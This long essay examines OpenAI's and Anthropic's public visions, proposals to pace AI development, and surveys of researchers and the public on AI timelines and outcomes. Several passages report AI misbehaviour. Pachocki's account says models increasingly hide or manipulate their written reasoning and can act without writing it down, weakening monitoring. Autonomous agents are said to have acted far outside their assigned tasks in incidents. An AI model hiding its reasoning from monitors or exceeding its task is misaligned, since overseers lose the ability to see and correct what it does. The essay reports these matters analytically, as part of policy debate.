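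American prices have kept rising, but this doesn't refute Altman, because he gave no starting date. Land is a more basic problem, because cheaper intelligence does little to increase its supply.

Two years later, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* promised abundance, faster economic growth and new scientific knowledge. Everyone would have help with almost any mental task, which would be a "great force multiplier for human ingenuity and creativity". OpenAI also warned of misuse, accidents and disruption, but thought the benefits were too great for society to give up AGI permanently. It suggested that the leading companies might one day need to agree to limit how quickly they increase the computing power used for new models.

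Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping oil and promises to do everything right someday. Even if the company is sincere, its profits may lead it to wait for final proof of danger that never comes.

By then OpenAI had also changed its mind about releasing models. In 2019 it hesitated to release GPT-2, an early language model, because it was unsure how the model would affect society. It later adopted "iterative deployment", releasing early versions so that people can get used to them and find their faults. Altman now calls the fear about GPT-2 misplaced, and in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) he ranks iterative deployment among the company's best decisions.

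Experience supports him on GPT-2, but the harmless release of a weak model is poor evidence that releasing stronger ones is safe. The new policy also suited OpenAI because it had products to sell. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

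### An AGI that hardly matters

At a New York Times conference in December 2024, Altman guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and would "matter much less". He expected the world to go on mostly as before, with a long period between AGI and superintelligence.

This seems implausible for AGI as the Charter defines it. Machines that outperformed people at most valuable work would matter a great deal to anyone who lives on a wage. Altman's remark makes more sense if he had a weaker system in mind and expected the large benefits and dangers to come only with superintelligence. A lower bar might also have been useful to OpenAI, because its agreement with Microsoft at the time did not cover AGI. The remark could reflect a sincere change of mind about what AGI would do, or only a change in how Altman defined it.

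In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), Sam Altman wrote that the takeoff had started and was less strange than one might expect. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He also predicted that AI able to find new insights would probably arrive in 2026, which turned out to be right, at least in mathematics.

That December, on OpenAI's tenth anniversary, he admitted in *Ten years* that daily life didn't feel very different from a decade before. He thought OpenAI was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within another ten years. Even then, he expected daily life to change very little in some sense, because people would care more about what other people do than about what machines do. But he also expected the people of 2035 to be able to do things we can't easily imagine. Because he made both predictions,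 almost any outcome in 2035 would prove him partly right.

Daily life had changed little in the three years since ChatGPT appeared. That is good evidence about chatbots but little evidence about a superintelligence, which nobody has used. The claim that little has changed is also convenient for a company that wants the public to accept what it is building.

In 2026 Altman admitted that he had misjudged AI's effect on jobs and how quickly people would adopt it. More evidence supported these admissions, because surveys and official statistics measure both employment and adoption. American unemployment was still low, and executives who used AI spent little of their week on it.

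### Deciding what is worth doing

In June 2026, OpenAI became more specific about people's role. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". They thought full automation would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They also thought that one of people's main long-term roles would be to decide what is worth doing, and that everyone on Earth would have a personal AGI to help them do it.

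The same plan begins with automating OpenAI's own work. The company believes that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research together with its researchers. People could still choose the goals, but those with a personal AGI would decide only what to do with their own and would have no say in how OpenAI uses its much larger supply of computing power. Altman had written in April that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and not only by the companies, but he did not describe such a process. In August he told an interviewer that people should "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

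In September, Pachocki gave technical reasons for worrying about that control. Today's models work through a problem in written steps before they answer. OpenAI reads these steps to see what a model is planning, and tries not to reward or punish them in training, so that the model has no incentive to hide its plans. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise in training. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

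Pachocki concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also thought Kurzweil had been about right on when machines would begin to overtake people. Yet OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, because he saw this as the only way to stay at the frontier. He added that the field as a whole should not necessarily accelerate such research greatly. A company in this position has a reason not to slow down before its competitors do, even if it believes they all should.

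### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has kept the hopes he expressed in 2024, including the "compressed 21st century" in medicine. In September 2026 he still thought AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He had a personal reason to be impatient, because his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. But by 2026 he wanted AI to advance more slowly.

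In January, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) compared humanity to an adolescent about to receive "almost unimaginable power". He asked only for limited rules that would do as little economic damage as possible. He wrote that much stronger action might become necessary, but that it would depend on stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than he had at the time.

Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI development, which METR's measurements at Anthropic later supported. The second was a serious incident in which autonomous agents acted far outside the task people had given them.

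Amodei had said what kind of evidence would change his mind before he changed it, which makes his explanation more credible than if he had come up with it afterwards. However, he was also the one who decided what counted as "imminent" and "concrete", and both terms leave a lot of room for judgment.

He also said he had seen little sense in the pause others proposed in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying their alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thought there was now plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

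This is a good argument about research, but a pause also gives governments time, however capable the models are. Amodei now gives more time for public debate as a reason to slow down, and legislators could have used that time in 2023 too. His earlier view was also convenient for Anthropic, which was then raising money to catch up with OpenAI.

He proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did, and has since begun working with such evaluators.

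### Fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators, and would limit the pace of AI development. He still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believed companies could build it safely.

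One of his proposals is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly better model, a company would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic would begin with an experimental 14-day wait. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

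The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days almost too inadequate for words. He supposed that AI would escape human control after six more generations of models, over which the 14-day waits would total 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

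Häggström's calculation assumes that all progress stops during each wait, but researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Two groups have estimated the delay, but both used versions of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their results are not independent.

| Wait after each new model | Delay until AI can do all AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
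|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | No estimate |

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives medians of very wide ranges and rounds the span of 60 to 90 days to two months. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and good practice for longer ones. The delayed training run would do much less, postponing dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research would continue.

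*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) compares its result with the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. In the paper's model, each day of a 60-day wait delays ASI by about two days. At that rate, gaining even one year would require a wait of about six months.

Häggström also asks why Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait by itself. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do. But a company acting alone can delay the frontier only by about the length of its lead. If Anthropic were three months ahead and stopped for a year, another company would reach the same point about three months after Anthropic would have. Häggström wants companies to stop and raise the alarm, which might persuade governments to stop the others. That could achieve much more than one company's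 wait, however long, but nobody knows how likely governments are to be persuaded.

Lifland's group wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. It expects aligning superintelligence to take many years, not the one or two that Amodei mentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that the right choices can make the risks very small. If Amodei is wrong, a short delay is far less useful.

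### A limit without a number

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, present human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how much smarter than people it becomes. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

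This goes much further than OpenAI's hope in 2015 that AI would extend people's wills. However, Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check it or suggest a penalty for breaking it. The education researcher Stephen Downes thought the proposal amounted to no limits at all (Downes 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*). It is also unclear how to measure human ability. If it includes what people can do with AI's help, the limit could rise as AI improves.

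OpenAI suggested measuring language models by their perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4.

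Pachocki (2026) had published OpenAI's perplexity scores eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although this let competitors see the company's progress more clearly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for publishing them despite the real disadvantage to itself, and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that this was more than Anthropic had done.

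Anthropic soon replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own scores on 4 December and offering to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, finds loss excellent for research but sees three problems with using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, it is easy to game, and it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A company near the limit would want a bad score, and could get one by, for example, leaving the kind of text used in the test out of its training data.

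Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best ones (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, limiting perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. For Anthropic, that would mean returning to roughly the pace METR measured before October 2025. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies would put more work into the later stages of training.

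A limit first restricts whichever company is ahead on the measure it uses, which is a reason for someone other than OpenAI or Anthropic to choose the measure. OpenAI's most useful suggestion may be that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor the models. Pachocki had already reported that monitoring was getting harder, so by OpenAI's standard the first limit could be close.

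### The charge of hype

Some critics think statements like these mainly serve to attract money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes "deep hype" as promises to transform civilisation at some vague point in the future. Ordinary hype ends in disappointment when the product arrives, but people can keep believing in deep hype because hardly anyone can check it, and its vagueness lets investors, researchers and governments each imagine the benefit they want. Unlike a promise to make better insulin, a promise of something that "benefits all of humanity" has no clear test. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that deep hype keeps investment coming, makes regulation look outdated and presents private companies as the natural guardians of humanity's future.

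This describes some of OpenAI's promises well. The company has never said how anyone could tell that AGI had benefited everyone. But the analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure whether the promises persuaded investors, who also had revenue and working products to consider. The paper doubts that AGI is technically feasible, which looks much less reasonable after a year in which a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Some of the forecasts are specific enough to fail. Altman's prediction of new insights in 2026 could have been wrong, and OpenAI's expectation for March 2028 still could be.

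Both companies also ask for more regulation in their 2026 statements, which would be odd if they wanted to make it look outdated. They may instead want rules they can easily comply with. According to Parekh, Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait. Investors evidently didn't expect the wait to cost much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

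A change is better evidence of a company's sincerity when it puts the company at a disadvantage. OpenAI says that in September, after another incident with an agent, it stopped training and testing its most capable models for a time "at a real competitive cost". It thinks shared rules are necessary so that careful companies don't fall behind. The pause partly answers Astral Codex Ten's worry that the company would wait forever, although it came after something had gone wrong. Dropping the promise about shareholders, by contrast, brought in the money OpenAI wanted.

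Amodei's outline for a law also includes two terms that an AI company might be expected to resist. Mowshowitz quotes him as arguing that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. Amodei also wrote that obeying the law shouldn't protect AI companies from being sued for harm they cause through carelessness. Even so, Anthropic could afford to comply with strict rules more easily than a small competitor could.

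## Surveys of researchers and the public, 2009 to 2026

Surveys show how far the expectations of Altman, Amodei and other well-known forecasters have spread. In 2006, few AI researchers shared them. At a conference that year for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those polled thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would, according to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016).

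### The AGI conferences

People who attended conferences on AGI were much more hopeful. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 participants at the March 2009 conference in Washington. Their median date for an even chance that AI would pass the Turing test was 2040, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. For Nobel-quality research it was 2045.

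The organisers' only question about outcomes was how probable a "negative-to-humanity outcome" would be if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first machine to pass the test. Four of the 21 participants put the probability above 60% for all three builders, and the rest disagreed widely. Participants expressed hopes only in their comments. One wanted societies to see AGI as a source of wealth, health and "early access to a long and pleasant retirement for everyone". Goertzel and colleagues thought such hopes were a main reason people worked on AGI.

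AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that 60 of more than 200 registered participants answered a shorter survey after the 2011 conference, and about 85% of respondents thought AGI would benefit humankind. This is consistent with the fears of 2009, because someone can expect a benefit and still see a substantial chance of disaster. But the views of people who attend a conference about building AGI are a poor guide to what other researchers think.

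### Enthusiasts and other experts

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom compared the enthusiasts with other experts in 2012 and 2013. They surveyed 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors. They asked when there would be an even chance of machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and received 170 replies. The median answer was 2040 among the AGI conference participants and only ten years later, 2050, among the most cited authors who replied.

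Müller and Bostrom then asked people to assume that such machines would exist and to say how positive or negative their overall long-run impact on humanity would be. Each person divided 100% among five outcomes. On average, they gave 52% to the two good outcomes, 31% to the two bad ones and 17% to the neutral one.

The AGI group put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 24%, compared with 8% for the most cited authors. It also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome, 28% compared with 20%.

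The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased. If other sceptics also declined, the survey overstated how convinced experts were. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied but got only three more answers, too few to show whether sceptics had been less likely to answer.

### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, a much broader population. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in any of six leading venues the year before. They offered $50 and received 2,778 replies. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".

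They also asked people to assume such machines would exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) prints the full wording, which gives "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of an extremely good outcome and human extinction as an example of an extremely bad one.

The table combines these results with the response rates in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) and the 2016 outcomes in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

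| Survey | Answers on the date | Response rate | Even chance of human-level AI by | Chance of an extremely good outcome | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | Unknown | 2040 | Not asked | Not asked on this scale |
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | Mean 24% | Mean 18% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors, 2013 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | Mean 20% | Mean 8% |
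| AI Impacts, 2016 | 259 | 21% | 2061 | Median 20% | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 461 | 17% | 2060 | Median about as in 2023 | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,714 | 15% | 2047 | Median 10% in universities, 13% in industry | Median 5%, mean 9% |

AI Impacts may have more recent survey results that it has not yet published. In a thread started by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon. In January 2026, the AI Impacts blog still did not list them.

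### What the table can't compare

The dates in the first three rows are for easier achievements than those in the last three. A machine can pass the Turing test, or do most jobs as well as a typical person, long before it does every task better and more cheaply than anyone. The later date given in 2016 therefore doesn't mean that researchers had become more sceptical.

Means and medians also differ a great deal when a few people are very worried. If nine people put the chance of disaster at 2% and a tenth puts it at 80%, the median is 2% and the mean is nearly 10%. The figures of 18% for 2013 and 5% for 2016 therefore don't show that fear fell. The mean was 8% for the most cited authors in 2013, then 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023 for conference authors, which is no clear trend. The 2013 mean comes from only 29 people, so one person changing their answer from 0% to 100% would raise it by more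 than three points.

Small changes in a question's wording can change forecasts more than years of progress do. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. They also asked half the participants for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance within a given number of years. The first group's answers implied that the chance would reach 50% in 17 years, and the second group's implied 34.

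The answers about extinction show the same problem. One group gave a median chance of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Another group, asked only about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so differences of a few percentage points between surveys mean very little.

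The results also depend on the analysis, because researchers must fit a curve to each person's few answers and then decide how to combine the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

Comparisons among the three AI Impacts surveys are safer, because the questions stayed nearly the same. The 2023 survey covered six venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the other respondents.

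### The date moved, and the outcome hardly did

Researchers' forecast of when machines will be able to do every task moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The most likely reason for the larger shift is that researchers saw how much the machines had improved when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys.

Researchers' views of the outcome changed much less than their expected dates did. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys. The median chance of an extremely good one fell from 20% in 2016 to between 10% and 13% in 2023. Most of that fall must have come before 2022, because the medians hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. The expected dates changed only after 2022.

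Respondents answer the outcome question on the assumption that the machines exist, so expecting them sooner need not change their answers. Better chatbots suggest that such machines may come sooner, but they don't show whether people will be able to control them. An earlier date also leaves less time to solve alignment, which could have made respondents more fearful, but the mean chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell.

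In 2023, about 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Researchers as a whole had not changed their view of Good's intelligence explosion since 2016. Their median answer was still that the argument for it had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

The new dates soon looked too late, at least for mathematics. In 2023 researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, but it took three.

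### Staff, forecasters and the public in 2026

By 2026 some of these expectations had reached the general public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults, surveying 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August (*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026). Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Even 39% is striking, since the enthusiasts of 2009 had expected a similar achievement in 2045.

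The gap was wider when people considered their own jobs. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers.

Outside experts gave later dates for a harder test. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

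These are the dates by which panelists expect most of the panel to agree that such AI exists, assuming this happens before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Agreement could come years after the AI is built. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results. Anthropic's staff could be right about a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and the panel right about 2050, because making one discovery requires much less than beating top professionals at every office job.

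About 58% of the panel's experts expected AI to have a positive effect on America over the next 20 years, compared with 70% of superforecasters and 42% of the public.

Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. When Grace and colleagues asked them in 2023 what pace would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower progress and 38% chose faster.

Their views of the outcome also varied by where they had studied. Those who had studied in Asia gave a higher median chance than those who had studied in North America to both an extremely good outcome (15% compared with 10%) and extinction (10% compared with 5%).

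### Leisure and personal control

Neither the 2009 survey nor Müller and Bostrom's included a question about leisure or shorter working hours. Someone who imagines a long retirement and someone who imagines a cure for cancer can both choose "extremely good" on the five-outcome question, so these answers don't show whether researchers ever shared the hope of a life without work.

In late 2025, Anthropic commissioned a survey that asked 51,993 Americans to choose their top three hopes for AI from 17 options. According to 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), 48% chose curing diseases and 23% chose making life easier. More respondents seem to want cures than an easier life, though an easier life doesn't necessarily mean a shorter working week.

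In the same survey, 64% of respondents worried that AI would take jobs and 56% that people would become unable to think without it. Only 15% trusted AI companies to manage what they build. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center describes similar fears that AI will weaken human abilities and that nobody can really control it.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI will make people better or worse at making difficult decisions, which is about as close as these surveys come to the subject of personal control. Among experts, 58% expected people to get better, compared with 37% of the public. Another 39% of the public expected people to get worse. Two-thirds of each group thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, which is a serious problem for Bostrom's hope that ties to other people would give purpose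 to a life of leisure.

### Why the groups disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what people have seen AI do. Among those who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of other Americans said it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three quarters. The two groups held similar views of what AI could already do, and in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to experience of AI rather than to different beliefs about how the labour market works.

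But experience can mislead, as it did for the programmers in METR's first trial, who believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's staff also do an unusual kind of work. Someone who writes code all day may be right to expect AI to do 80% of it soon, while a nurse may also be right to expect much less.

Self-selection also seems to produce both early dates for AGI and strong fears about it, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join an AI company, attend an AGI conference or answer a survey about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median estimate of about 50% for the chance of extinction or a similar disaster before the talks began. Researchers had given 5% in answer to a nearly identical question in 2023. Among the volunteers in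 Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%.

Financial interest is harder to separate from belief. Many of Anthropic's staff probably own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, and the company published the comparison. But financial interest alone doesn't explain why the AGI researchers of 2012 gave the highest chance of catastrophe, or why superforecasters, who generally have no AI product to sell, are more hopeful than the experts. The public has a financial interest too, since most adults live on wages, and someone whose job AI might replace has more to fear from its success than a researcher paid to build it.
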